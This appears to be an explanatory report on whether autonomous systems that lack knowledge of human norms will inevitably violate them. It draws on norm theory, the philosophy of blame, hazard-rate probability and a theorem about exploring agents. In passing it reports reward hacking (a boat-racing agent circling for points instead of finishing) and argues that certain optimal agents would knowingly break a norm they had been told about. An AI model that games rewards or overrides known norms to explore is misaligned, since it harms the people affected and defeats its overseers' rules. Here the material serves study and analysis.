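# Will an autonomous system that does not know human norms inevitably violate them?

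## What does the claim say, and who has argued for it?

People who live or work together follow many unwritten rules. A recurring claim in AI safety and robot ethics is that an autonomous system, a machine that makes at least some of its own decisions, will sooner or later break such rules if it does not know them. If this is true, builders have to find a way to teach machines the rules; otherwise, it may sometimes be enough to confine the machine or limit it to a narrow task.

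According to the claim, an autonomous system that does not know human norms will eventually violate one. A care robot starting work in a residential home, for example, has to carry meals, collect cups and keep the lounge tidy. The residents have lived together for years, and they all treat the armchair by the window as one woman's, though she does not own it. Staff knock and wait even when a bedroom door is open. Nobody clears the cards from the corner table, because the game there runs for days. The robot's instructions include none of these norms, and the staff did not think to mention them because they can hardly remember learning them. If the claim is right, the robot will one day clear away the cards or break a similar norm.

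### Norms, laws, preferences and values

A norm is a rule, written or unwritten, that a community treats as binding and backs with disapproval or other sanctions. A sanction is any response that leaves the violator worse off, from a frown to a fine or exclusion from the group. The rule about the cards is a norm if the residents would scold whoever cleared the table.

Some researchers leave sanctions out of the definition. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) define a norm as an instruction to do or avoid something in a given context, which enough members of a community both follow and demand that others follow. They point out that a community might never have needed a sanction to maintain a norm. The two definitions are similar if "backs" means being ready to respond, since people can be ready without ever having to do so.

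Norms differ from shared preferences because people demand that others follow them. Malle and colleagues observe that many people put milk in their coffee but do not require it of each other, whereas they do require each other to queue for coffee. Norms also differ from values such as fairness or dignity, which cover a much wider range of situations, because a norm tells people what to do in a particular setting. In Tufts Now's *Building in Guardrails on Robots and AI* (2024), the roboticist Matthias Scheutz says that opening an umbrella over his head during a meeting would offend nobody's values but would still be outside the norms. Laws overlap with norms, but an identifiable institution announces a law, usually in writing, and officials often enforce it, whereas nobody in particular issued the rule about the cards. A statute that people have stopped backing remains law but is no longer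 a norm.

*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) presents a model of why people keep rules that assumes neither a government able to punish nor an inborn taste for obedience. An earlier version appeared in *What is Law?* (2012). In the model, a group needs a shared classification of which acts deserve punishment. It also needs third parties, people whom the act did not wrong, who are willing to punish those acts by withdrawing cooperation or spoiling the offender's reputation. A resident who scolds a newcomer over something the others find harmless achieves little, and a classification that nobody enforces gives a selfish person no reason to heed it. But where people expect one another to punish the same acts, avoiding those acts is in each person's interest and the pattern sustains itself, which game theorists call an equilibrium. The group has law when some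 institution can state the classification, and so change behaviour by changing it.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) that people follow a social norm on condition that they expect others to follow it and believe that others expect it of them. Arnold and Scheutz summarise the idea by describing norms as both behaviour and judgments about how people are supposed to do things. *PAVE* (2026), an architecture for simulated agents, quantifies one of these expectations by having a language model estimate, on a scale from 1 to 100, how strongly an agent believes that others think one ought to follow a rule such as stopping at a red light.

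On either account, a newcomer can see every object in the lounge and still miss the norm, because the norm consists of what the residents expect and would object to. The Hadfield–Weingast account adds a difficulty for machines. Punishment keeps selfish people in line because they foresee and dislike it, so a scolding gives no guidance to a robot that does not register it.

### The argument in five premises

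No canonical text argues for the claim in so many words. The version below is a reconstruction from arguments that come near it.

1. Norms apply to the agent.
2. The agent does not know them.
3. Some of the actions open to the agent would violate them.
4. Nothing else steers the agent away from those actions.
5. The agent acts for long enough, or in enough different situations.

Therefore the agent will violate a norm.

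Premise 1 is disputable, since one might hold that a rule cannot bind an agent that has no way of knowing it. In its favour, Scheutz and Little cite growing evidence that people expect robots in human settings to follow the same norms as humans (*Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*).

"Does not know" in premise 2 means that the agent has no representation of the norm that could affect what it does. Such an agent is norm-unaware. Conformity means acting within a norm for any reason. Compliance is the narrower case in which the agent does so because it recognises the norm. A norm-unaware agent cannot comply, but it can still conform by luck or because its task never takes it near a violation.

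Premise 3 also covers omissions. Malle and colleagues count both prescriptions and prohibitions as norms, so a robot cannot always avoid violating norms by standing still in the corridor. If a resident falls, for example, it may violate one by failing to call for help.

The claim depends mostly on premise 4. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) includes a category for norm-unaware agents and describes outside agencies that control them by regimentation, which means arranging the environment, or the agent's options, so that the agent cannot carry out the violation. A locked bedroom door stops the robot from barging in, even though the robot doesn't know that people knock. Anyone who asserts the claim must also assert that neither regimentation nor a lucky fit between the task and the norms will prevent the violations that knowledge would have prevented.

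Premise 5 matters most in an open-ended environment, where new situations and norms keep appearing, so no fixed list covers them. A robot that pushes one trolley along one corridor may run out of new ways to err within a week, but a robot in the lounge can face new rules every month as new residents arrive.

### What "inevitably" and "does not know" can mean

Someone who grants all five premises still has to decide what "inevitably" means. On a limit reading, the probability that the agent has violated some norm approaches one as the number of its actions grows without bound. On a practical reading, that probability gets close enough to one during an actual deployment, such as three years in the home, that the manager should plan for a violation. On a task reading, a violation is certain on a particular job, regardless of how long the agent operates, because every way it would pursue its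 goal violates a norm. For example, a robot ordered to clear every table by six o'clock will clear the cards.

One of these readings can be true of a robot when another is false. Suppose a robot has a constant one-in-a-billion chance of a violation each day. The limit reading is true of it, but on average it would run for more than two million years before its first violation. Another robot might have a 99 per cent chance of violating a norm in its first month and no chance afterwards, because the staff then fence off everything it could get wrong. The manager should expect a violation, so the practical reading is true, but the limit reading is false because the probability never rises above 99 per cent. The certainty about the card table doesn't apply to a robot that only carries meals. The limit reading is the easiest to prove, but people deploying machines care about the practical reading,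 so an argument for the first can easily be mistaken for an argument for the second.

A system may also be ignorant of all human norms or only some. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How can researching normativity help us align AI with human values?* recounts a 2020 talk in which Gillian Hadfield, the legal scholar and economist behind the model of punishment above, imagined a visitor from Venus who has no idea what people on earth think is acceptable. A care robot, by contrast, might know many human norms, including the one against taking other people's things, and lack only the rule about the cards.

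General knowledge leaves many such gaps. When Malle and colleagues asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95 per cent of the norms they collected applied to only one scene. People also did not fully agree about a single scene, and agreement on the eight most common norms ranged from 94 per cent down to 21 per cent. So the claim about total ignorance could be true but have little bearing on a machine that has learned most of the general rules. The claim about local ignorance applies to almost any newcomer, including a human one.

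### The nearest arguments in the literature

In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2019), Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield called it commonplace to assert that designers will have to build autonomous agents to follow human norms and laws. They added that many of these rules are largely invisible. That assertion is about what designers must do, and more argument is needed to predict what happens if they fail.

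In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) supply part of the argument, drawing on the economics of contracts. A complete contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Nobody can write one, because the parties cannot foresee every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and some terms would depend on facts that no court could verify. A reward function, the rule that scores an AI agent's actions, has the same problems. For example, OpenAI rewarded one system with points in a boat-racing game, and the system went in circles hitting the targets that earned points without finishing the race.

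Their main example, taken from earlier work by Dario Amodei and colleagues, is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later a vase stands in its path. The robot's reward depends only on the boxes, so it goes through the vase. A human mover whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around it. Her contract also has implied terms, which come from the norms and institutions around it, and if she breaks the vase she may have to pay for it, lose work later or feel ashamed. Both parties knew when they signed that these terms would fill the gaps in the contract.

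Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe this as common sense about what society will sanction, which depends on the circumstances. People may not mind a broken vase if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, but the patients will mind a great deal if they believe that breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that writing a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want machines that can read a community and predict its responses, an ability researchers now call normative competence.

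The argument gives strong reasons to expect gaps in rewards. The authors call faulty rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and write that aligning robots with humans will "inevitably require" tools for bringing in outside norms. But neither statement shows that a violation is inevitable. If the vase were a metre to the left of the robot's path, it would survive, even though the robot would know no more about vases.

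Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, drew on this work in January 2019 to propose norm-following as a way to make AI safe. Shah divides the problem into learning what to do and learning what not to do, and expects ordinary AI research to keep improving the first. Shah argues that safety work should concentrate on the second, because catastrophe happens when a system does not know what not to do. A system that only followed norms would not pursue human values unsupervised, but people would stay in charge, use it as a tool and go on to build better ones.

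Shah also thinks that norms may be easier to learn than values. Children learn them, and researchers can check a machine's answers against norms they already know. Even the state of a room can be evidence of norms, since a clean carpet suggests that people here do not cross it in muddy shoes. Shah concedes, however, that following norms does not obviously involve maximising anything, which makes it awkward to fit into existing AI methods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield hold that reading norms is necessary for alignment, while Shah suggests that following them may be enough to avoid catastrophe. Shah starts from catastrophe and infers ignorance of norms, and the proposal does not depend on the claim that ignorance inevitably leads to violation.

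Malle and colleagues write that no human community can exist without norms, and they infer that communities of humans and machines will not succeed without them either. To comply with a norm, by their definition, a robot must know that others follow it and demand it, and must try to follow it for that reason. Their argument explains why people would want robots to comply in this sense, but it does not rule out a robot that conforms to norms without such knowledge.

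Scheutz comes closest to saying that trouble is certain. In an earlier book chapter, *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, he argues that current and future robots will harm humans despite all the standard precautions, because the world is "open". Things turn up that no designer anticipated, and people put robots to uses that nobody imagined. Giving a robot the ability to learn makes this worse in one respect, because it leaves the designer with even less control. In one of his examples, the precaution itself causes the injury when a warehouse robot stops suddenly to avoid a worker, who then runs into it. *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents* (Scheutz, 2017) makes the weaker claim that systems which fail to meet human normative expectations risk causing harm.

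This is nearly the argument in five premises, since the open world serves as premise 5 and the limits of precaution support premise 4. However, its conclusion is about harm, which is different from violating a norm. The warehouse robot injures someone without clearly breaking a rule, and the care robot breaks a rule by tidying away the cards but injures nobody. Scheutz also argues from examples and gives no rates. The examples are good grounds for expecting that some robots will go wrong somewhere, but much weaker grounds for being certain that any particular robot will.

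Scheutz and Little argue more narrowly that machines that learn normative behaviour by trial and error, without representing the norms themselves, typically violate norms while they learn, because they do not yet know what people allow or forbid. Their claim covers only this family of methods, during training.

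## Can an agent violate a norm it does not know?

Scheutz and Little describe machines that violate norms they have not yet learned, and the claim about autonomous systems also assumes that an agent can violate a norm it does not know. Some philosophers would deny this. If a norm cannot bind an agent that does not know it, premise 1 of the argument is false whenever premise 2 is true, and the claim fails regardless of how robots behave.

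A hypothetical delivery robot is carrying groceries across a small town when it meets a funeral procession. Nobody in this town passes between the coffin and the family, so drivers stop and pedestrians wait on the kerb. The robot has no representation of this norm. It detects a gap behind the coffin that is wide enough to cross, and it crosses. It touches nobody and does not slow the procession, but the mourners are furious and think it has violated a norm. Whether they are right depends on what counts as a violation.

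### Fitting a rule and following it

If the robot had set out ten minutes later, it would have met no procession and so would have conformed to the norm without complying with it.

In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, Kant separates acting "as duty requires" from acting "because duty requires", and in his view only the second has moral worth. His example of the first is a shopkeeper who keeps one fixed price for everybody, so that even a child can buy from him safely, but does so because it is good for business. Kant also sees a practical difference, since a person who tells the truth out of fear of the consequences has to work them out each time and will sometimes find that lying is to their advantage.

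Complying with a norm is less demanding than acting from duty in Kant's sense. A shopkeeper who prices fairly because he knows the town would shun him for cheating complies with the norm, though Kant would give him no moral credit. A shopkeeper who has never heard of fair pricing and charges everyone the same price to save time only conforms to the norm.

Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar distinction without bringing in morality. Suppose someone sees the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and writes 1, 4, 9, 16 underneath. The answers fit the rule of squaring, but also any number of other rules. The formula n² + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4) gives the same four answers, but for 5 it gives 49 instead of 25. Wittgenstein counted a rule as involved in the calculation only if an expression of it, such as a formula or a table, was part of the working.

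Anyone who watches the robot has the same problem. If it goes a month without crossing a procession, it may be following the town's norm, or it may be following a routing rule that keeps it off Church Street before noon. A record without violations is therefore weak evidence that a machine has learned a norm. An observer could distinguish the two explanations by watching what the robot does during an afternoon funeral.

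*The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (Heuer, 2023) applies the same distinction to reasons in explaining the work of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Heuer sees nothing wrong with conforming to a reason without being guided by it. If you promised to meet a friend for lunch, you keep the promise by turning up, even if you go only because you enjoy the company.

Compliance is still useful because people who are guided by a reason are often more likely to conform to it. But if your friends are throwing you a surprise party, you have a reason to go that you can't act on without spoiling the surprise. If norms work like this, knowing a norm matters because it makes conformity more likely, and how much more likely depends on the agent and its surroundings.

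### If the act alone decides

On the act-based view, a violation is an act or omission contrary to a norm that applies to the agent, regardless of what the agent knew. The robot passed between the coffin and the family, so it violated the norm.

The law often treats people as having broken a rule even if they did not know it existed. Under the maxim that ignorance of the law is no excuse, a driver who exceeds a new speed limit has broken the law even if he has not heard about the change. For strict liability offences, the prosecution also does not have to prove intent or carelessness, so a shop that sells spoiled meat may commit an offence even if the owner believed the meat was fresh. Such rules exist partly because people would otherwise benefit from staying ignorant, and partly because courts have trouble establishing what somebody knew.

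Neither doctrine settles the robot's case. Both apply to people and companies, which can usually look up the law because governments publish it. The custom about funerals isn't written down in the same way, and the robot may have had no way to learn it.

Better support comes from cases where the offender could not reasonably have known. In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, Rosen (1999) imagines Ed, who strays onto private land without realising it while walking through the woods. Ed has no right to be there, and Rosen supposes that trespass is wrong whether or not the trespasser knows. Similarly, if a tourist walks into a temple in his shoes, the attendants ask him to take them off and forgive him because he didn't know, which makes sense only if he broke the rule.

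Some norms concern the agent's reasons for acting. Heuer discusses a parent who promises to choose a school on the child's interests alone, ignoring the fees and the commute. Two parents who make this promise could pick the same school, one for the child's sake and the other for the short commute, and only the second would break the promise. For norms like this, "the act" has to include the reason behind it. But an agent can still violate such a norm without knowing the norm. An official who gives a contract to a friend out of friendship violates a norm against favouritism even if the official has never heard of it.

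### If norms bind only agents that can recognise them

A branch that fell between the coffin and the family would disrupt the funeral at least as badly as the robot did, but nobody would accuse the branch of breaking a custom. On the recognition view, norms bind only agents that can recognise them, so an ignorant robot, like the branch, may cause harm or distress but cannot violate a norm.

Kant gives one basis for this view. He writes that everything in nature works according to laws, but only rational beings can act according to their conception of a law. A command makes sense only when addressed to a will that it could guide. Raz similarly argues in *Reason, Reasons & Normativity* for an "inherent relation" between reasons and our rational faculties.

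According to Heuer's summary of Raz, an agent has a reason to do something if doing it has value and the agent could do it for that reason. Waiting for the mourners has value, but the robot could not wait for them out of respect for their custom, because nothing in it represents that custom. So the robot does not have that reason to wait, and if norms bind agents by giving them reasons, this norm does not bind the robot.

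Even if a norm does not bind the agent, it may bind someone else. In *Regulated MAS*, Noriega, Chopra and colleagues ask whether the regulations of an online marketplace apply to the software agents trading there or to the people who sent them. They answer that the regulations usually apply to the people, just as a business owner remains answerable for a tax filing that an accountant prepared. On that reasoning, the delivery company violated the norm through its robot. Noriega and colleagues allow that a program acting on its own behalf in a virtual world could itself be subject to that world's rules.

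Whether an agent is bound by a norm it does not know depends on what "able to recognise" means. Kant believed that even the most ordinary person can know what duty requires, so his argument excludes things without reason but does little to settle whether a rational newcomer is bound by a local custom they have not heard of. If a general capacity to learn is enough, a robot that could have learned the norm by watching drivers stop was bound by it. Ignorance exempts the robot only if being bound requires the ability to recognise this particular norm at the moment of acting.

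Oddly, under that strict version, if the company taught its robot about funerals on Monday night, the same crossing would be a violation on Tuesday but not on Monday. The company could also keep its robots' violations at zero by making sure they learn nothing about the towns they work in. A defender of the view can fairly reply that the crossings still matter and that the company has to answer for them, but then the number of violations no longer measures what the mourners are angry about.

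### If ignorance changes only the blame

A third view is that the robot violated the norm, but that ignorance can affect whether anyone deserves blame. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of John, who works at a fitness centre and presses a button that he takes for a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. The act was wrong because it injured Mary for no good reason, but John seems blameless unless he knew what he was doing. Philosophers also debate whether, to be blameworthy, he must have known that the act was wrong, what it could lead to and that he had an alternative.

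The article describes an excuse as a consideration that blocks blame for someone who has acted wrongly. So if ignorance excuses an agent, the agent has still acted wrongly.

Rosen calls the difference between a wrong act and a blameworthy agent "the crucial distinction in this area". Ed the trespasser is to blame if he carelessly walked past clear signs, but not if he looked for signs and missed them. He could have checked the property records at the municipal office, but ordinary prudence does not require a walker to do that.

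Ed is ignorant of a fact. Rosen argues that ignorance of a moral principle can excuse someone in the same way, a position he also defends in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003). His example is a Sumerian lord who buys and sells slaves in a society where nobody objects to slavery. Rosen has no doubt that this is wrong, but he does not blame the lord, because he thinks it would have taken a moral genius to see it at the time. The delivery robot resembles the lord more than it resembles Ed, because it may correctly identify the coffin, the mourners and the gap, and lack only the rule.

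Michael Zimmerman and Rosen take this reasoning much further. Suppose that John is to blame for not knowing what the button does. Then he must have done something earlier that caused his ignorance, such as throwing away the instruction booklet unread. They argue that he is to blame for that earlier act only if he knew it was wrong, or if his not knowing came from an even earlier fault. On their argument, blame must always trace back to an act that the person knew was wrong. An agent that has never knowingly done wrong would therefore never be to blame, so the robot would not be to blame for interrupting funerals.

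Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, rejects this conclusion, beginning with examples about ordinary facts. Anne puts cyanide in Bill's coffee, blamelessly believing that it is sugar, and she may be blameless for poisoning him. Alice thinks her spoon is equally likely to hold sugar or cyanide, and puts the contents in Bob's coffee anyway. She does not believe that it is cyanide either, but she is plainly to blame. Harman concludes that merely lacking a true belief cannot excuse someone, though a false belief might.

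Harman argues that even a sincere false belief about morality often fails to excuse. One of her examples is a businessman who has discussed his ruthless practices with his brother, thought hard about them and decided that they are acceptable. She considers him blameworthy because people ought to believe the moral truths that bear on what they do. She suggests that such beliefs deserve blame when they involve caring too little about what is morally significant. The dispute is over whether blame must start from a choice that the person knew to be wrong. In *Ethics of ignorance*, Wieland (2020) uses "volitionism" for the view that culpable ignorance requires such awareness and "attributionism" for the view that a lack of moral concern is enough.

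The robot doesn't fit either side well. It has no belief about whether crossing is acceptable, so on Harman's argument it lacks the false belief that might excuse it. But unlike Alice, the robot had no warning that something was wrong. Accusing it of caring too little also makes little sense if it cannot care about anything. Fleig-Goldstein (2025), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that an AI system can be accountable when it has strong enough commitments to the relevant norms. A robot with no representation of the funeral norm would not meet that condition.

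The company is a more natural target for blame, particularly if it never asked anyone about local customs, because its own ignorance might then be culpable. Smith (1983) sets out three positions on whether culpable ignorance excuses the later wrong: fully, partly or not at all.

Rosen and Harman disagree about whether to blame people who do wrong in ignorance, but they agree that those people do wrong. Zimmerman, however, argues in a 2008 book that ignorance affects what we ought to do as well as how others should judge us. If that is right, and if the same is true of customs as of moral obligations, whether an agent violated a norm could depend partly on the evidence available to it.

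### What happens to the inevitability claim

Under the strict recognition view, the claim that an ignorant system will inevitably violate norms is false by definition, so no experiment could show it to be true. The robot could cut through any number of funerals without violating a norm.

If the act alone determines whether a norm has been violated, the claim is a prediction about behaviour: the robot will at some point cross a funeral procession or break another of the town's norms. The prediction is the same if ignorance excuses the robot, since an excused violation is still a violation. It could be true of one robot and false of another, depending on their routes, their tasks and how often the town holds funerals.

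From here on, this report uses "violation" in the act-based sense. This sense leaves the question of blame open and fits the townspeople's objection, which is to the crossing itself. It also makes the claim testable, because a town council deciding whether to license the robots can count crossings on video without first settling whether a machine can recognise a custom. Someone who prefers the recognition view can read "violation" as an act that would have been a violation if done by a person who knew the norm, and will count the same number of crossings.

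## Does enough time make a violation certain?

The simplest reason to expect a town's delivery robots to cross a funeral procession at least once is that they will run for a long time. Anything that has some chance of happening each day tends to happen eventually. This argument doesn't depend on what the robots are trying to do.

### A small chance, many times over

The violation hazard is the probability that an agent violates a norm at a particular step, given that it has not done so before. Suppose the hazard is p at every step. The agent gets through one step without a violation with probability 1 − p, and through T steps with probability (1 − p)^T. The chance of at least one violation in T steps is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^T.

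With p = 0.001, the chance of at least one violation is about 63 per cent after 1,000 steps and 99 per cent after 5,000. If each step is a delivery and the robot makes 20 a day, it will reach 5,000 steps in about eight months.

A larger number of norms has the same effect as a longer time. The residents of a care home may have 200 norms that a new robot does not know. If the robot has a 1 per cent chance of violating each norm in its first month, and the chances are independent, it has about an 87 per cent chance of violating at least one (1 − 0.99^200). But if all 200 chances depend on a single fact, such as whether the staff switched on a setting that keeps the robot away from the residents and their belongings, the robot violates either all of the norms or none. The chance of any violation is then only 1 per cent.

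### When the hazard changes

The hazard may change from step to step. If the hazards at successive steps are h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, the chance of never violating the norm is the product (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)… Biró and Curbelo (2020) show in *Weak independence of events and the converse of the Borel-Cantelli Lemma* that, if no hazard equals 1, this product is zero exactly when the hazards add up to infinity. One direction follows from the fact that 1 − x is at most e^(−x) for any x between 0 and 1. The product is therefore at most e raised to minus the sum of the hazards, so it falls to zero if that sum grows without bound.

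A hazard can therefore stay above zero forever without making a violation certain. Suppose the hazard at step t is 1/(t + 1)², which is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second and 1/16 at the third. Each factor in the product is then t(t + 2)/(t + 1)², and the first T factors multiply to (T + 2)/(2(T + 1)). This is 3/4 after one step and 2/3 after two, and it approaches 1/2 as T grows. An agent with this hazard therefore has a 1/2 probability of never violating the norm.

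A hazard of 1/(t + 1) at step t also shrinks towards zero, but too slowly to keep a violation from becoming certain. The chance of no violation in T steps is 1/(T + 1), which goes to zero as T grows.

| Hazard at step t | Chance of a violation within 100 steps | Within 10,000 steps | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.5% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 1/(t + 1) | 99.0% | 99.99% | 100% |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 49.5% | 50.0% | 50% |
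| 0.001/t | 0.5% | 1.0% | 100% |

The agent with a hazard of 0.001/t is certain to commit a violation on the limit reading of "inevitably", but the number of steps it would need to reach even a 50 per cent chance is about 300 digits long. A manager has far more reason to worry about the agent with a hazard of 1/(t + 1)², although its violation is not inevitable on that reading.

### Why independence matters

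Textbooks usually state this result for a sequence of events, such as a crossing at the first funeral, a crossing at the second, and so on. According to the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, if the events are independent and their probabilities add up to infinity, infinitely many of them happen with probability one. The lemma fails without independence (*Borel Cantelli*, Harvard University lecture notes).

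For example, suppose an engineer tosses a coin to choose a robot's route. One route crosses every funeral procession and the other crosses none. Before the toss, the chance of a crossing is one half at each funeral, so over an endless series of funerals these chances add up to infinity. But the robot still has a one-half chance of never crossing a procession.

Using hazards avoids this problem because a hazard already takes the past into account. In the coin example, the hazard is one half at the first funeral and zero at every later one, since a robot that got through the first without a violation must be on the safe route. The hazards add up to one half, so a violation is not certain. Biró and Curbelo credit this conditional version of the lemma, which does not require independence, to F. Thomas Bruss.

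The ordinary version also works under weaker conditions. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved in 1959 that it is enough for each pair of events to be independent. Chung and Erdős (1952), in *On the Application of the Borel-Cantelli Lemma*, describe another condition as requiring that the remote past have "no overwhelming effect on the present". A machine can easily fail this condition, because its training and configuration may still shape everything it does long afterward. A robot that starts with a safe habit may therefore keep it for good.

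### Do real hazards shrink?

A hazard can shrink even if the agent never learns the norm. The staff might move the card table after a few near misses, or the robot might settle into a routine and meet fewer new situations. A scolding after the first violation doesn't affect this hazard, which concerns only agents that have not yet committed one.

A group's average hazard can also fall when nothing about its members has changed. Suppose half the robots in a fleet have a hazard of 10 per cent a day and the other half have a hazard of 0.1 per cent. The average is about 5 per cent on the first day. By day 51, nearly all the robots with clean records are from the safer half, and the average hazard among them is about 0.15 per cent. Each robot's own hazard is the same as before, and all of them will eventually violate a norm. A manager who saw only the falling average might wrongly conclude that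 the robots were learning.

Researchers have run into this difficulty with data on how often AI agents fail at tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) analysed results from METR, a research organisation that tests agents on tasks of different lengths. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. One rationale is that a long task is a chain of steps, each with an independent chance of a failure that ends the attempt. On this model, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

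Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve called the Weibull distribution. Its shape parameter, k, is 1 if the hazard is constant and less than 1 if it falls over time. The estimates of k for AI agents were mostly around 0.6, and the estimate for humans was about 0.37.

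However, even a hazard that falls in this way adds up to infinity over time, so the chance of success still approaches zero as tasks get longer. With k = 0.6, an agent has about a 6 per cent chance of completing a task ten times as long as those it completes half the time, compared with 0.1 per cent if the hazard were constant.

Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates for tasks of different lengths cannot show whether the hazard falls at all. Tasks vary in difficulty, just as the robots in the fleet vary in safety, so a mixture of tasks can appear to have a falling hazard even when the hazard of each task is constant or rising.

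Running an agent on the same task several times shows how much of the variation comes from the tasks. Zhao found that METR's repeated runs did not show a falling hazard for any model. For five leading models in the earlier of two data releases, the runs were evidence against a constant or falling hazard. In the later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

These conclusions also rest on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, including that repeated runs of the same task are independent. If a faulty server ruins a whole batch of runs, their outcomes will match for reasons unrelated to the task, which can make the hazard appear to rise. Zhao therefore also compared runs from different batches, and the result for the five models still held.

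Failing at a task is different from violating a norm, but researchers could estimate the hazards of both in similar ways. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) followed language-model agents for up to 20 steps and recorded when each first made a "claim", which ended its episode. It estimated the chance of a claim at each step, given no earlier claim, using a model that allowed this chance to rise or fall over time. Applying the same method to violations would give a violation hazard. But no finite record could show whether the hazards add up to infinity, because that depends on all the steps still to come.

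### A theorem about agents that must try everything

To prove that a violation is certain, we need a reason why the hazard cannot fade away. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives such a reason for certain learning agents, which must keep exploring to be sure of eventually performing well.

At each step, such an agent chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its environment is the set of rules that generate the observations and rewards, and is computable if a program could calculate their probabilities. The agent's value at any point is a weighted average of the rewards it can expect from then on, with little weight on the distant future.

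An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its value approaches the best value available from its current position. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the gap between the two values goes to zero. In the weak version, only the average gap over time must go to zero, so the agent can keep making bad mistakes as long as they become rare enough. Both versions count an agent as optimal if it has fallen into a trap it cannot leave, since no other behaviour would do better from there.

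The main theorem is that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability one. An event is a set of possible histories, and a history is the complete record of the agent's actions, observations and rewards. An event remains accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable kind of situation in which following a fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would have at least some fixed chance of causing it. The chance can be as small as one in a million, but it must not shrink towards zero.

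The theorem also assumes that the agent's value in its real environment never approaches 1, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. In other words, nothing the agent can do will lead to near-maximal rewards forever. An agent that had found such rewards could stop exploring because there would be nothing better to find.

The central step is a lemma that the agent must "try everything". Suppose the delivery robot is strongly asymptotically optimal, funerals keep taking place, and the robot eventually stops crossing processions for good.

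1. Imagine a second town that has been exactly like the real one so far, but where one more crossing would bring maximal rewards for ever. This is absurd, but a program could simulate such a town, so the robot's guarantee of optimality has to cover it.
2. The robot never makes that crossing. It therefore has the same experiences in both towns and behaves in the same way.
3. In the second town, the best available value at every funeral is 1, because the robot only has to cross. By the No Heaven assumption, its actual value stays below 1 by some margin.
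4. The gap therefore never closes, and the robot is not asymptotically optimal after all.

So a robot with the guarantee must keep crossing processions. The proof needs one more step for events that the agent doesn't fully control. If each attempt has at least a probability ε > 0 of causing the event, each attempt multiplies the chance that the event has not happened yet by at most 1 − ε, and that chance approaches zero as the attempts continue. This is the same as the constant-hazard calculation, except that the agent's need to explore now explains why the attempts never stop.

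The theorem for weakly optimal agents is slightly narrower, because it covers only opportunities that continue to make up at least some minimum share of the agent's steps. If the share of the robot's steps with a funeral to cross fell toward zero, a weakly optimal robot might never cross one, even if there were infinitely many funerals.

### What the theorem implies about norms

Cohen and colleagues were mainly thinking of the event "the agent gets destroyed". If that event becomes inaccessible, they call the agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its freedom to become unable to get itself destroyed.

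If the event is instead "the agent violates norm N", then a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability one, either violate N or lose the opportunity to do so. The agent can lose this opportunity without being incapacitated. For example, a railing along the funeral route would remove the opportunity, and the robot could still deliver groceries everywhere else. The theorem is therefore compatible with preventing violations by regimentation.

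The proof also does not depend on the agent's ignorance. Even if the company told the robot about the funeral custom and the robot represented it perfectly, the robot would still have to perform well in the imaginary town where one more crossing brings endless rewards. It would therefore eventually cross a procession knowing that this is forbidden. A robot that refused to cross, however large the possible reward, would no longer be asymptotically optimal.

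The theorem shows that certain agents will violate norms because they never stop exploring, even if they are told the norms. It does not show that ignorance of norms leads to violations, because it does not cover an ignorant robot without the guarantee.

Most practical methods explore less thoroughly. A common one is to act at random with a small probability at each step. If that probability is constant and a random action always has the same chance of violating the norm, a violation is certain. But designers often reduce exploration over time. Suppose the robot acts at random with probability 1/t at step t, and one random action in ten during a funeral would make it cross the procession. If there is a funeral at every step, the chances of a random crossing add up to infinity. If funerals occur only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the chances add up to 1/10, so the robot has at most a 10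 per cent chance of ever crossing a procession at random. Cohen and colleagues point out that this kind of exploration can miss very rare features of an environment, so it does not make an agent asymptotically optimal in general.

### Violations that leave no trace

The theorem applies only to events that are sets of the agent's own histories, and some violations do not fit this definition. Suppose the robot passes between two cars in thick fog. It violates the norm if the cars are part of a funeral procession, but its sensors may record exactly the same thing if they belong to commuters. The robot's history alone then does not determine whether it violated the norm, so the theorem does not apply directly.

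Cohen and colleagues face a related problem in defining destruction. They suggest imagining a person who reads the agent's history and answers whether the agent seems to have been destroyed. They count the agent as destroyed if at some point the person would say yes with a probability above 0.9. A resident of the town could judge the robot's log in the same way. This would help with borderline cases, but the resident could not tell from the log whose cars were in the fog.

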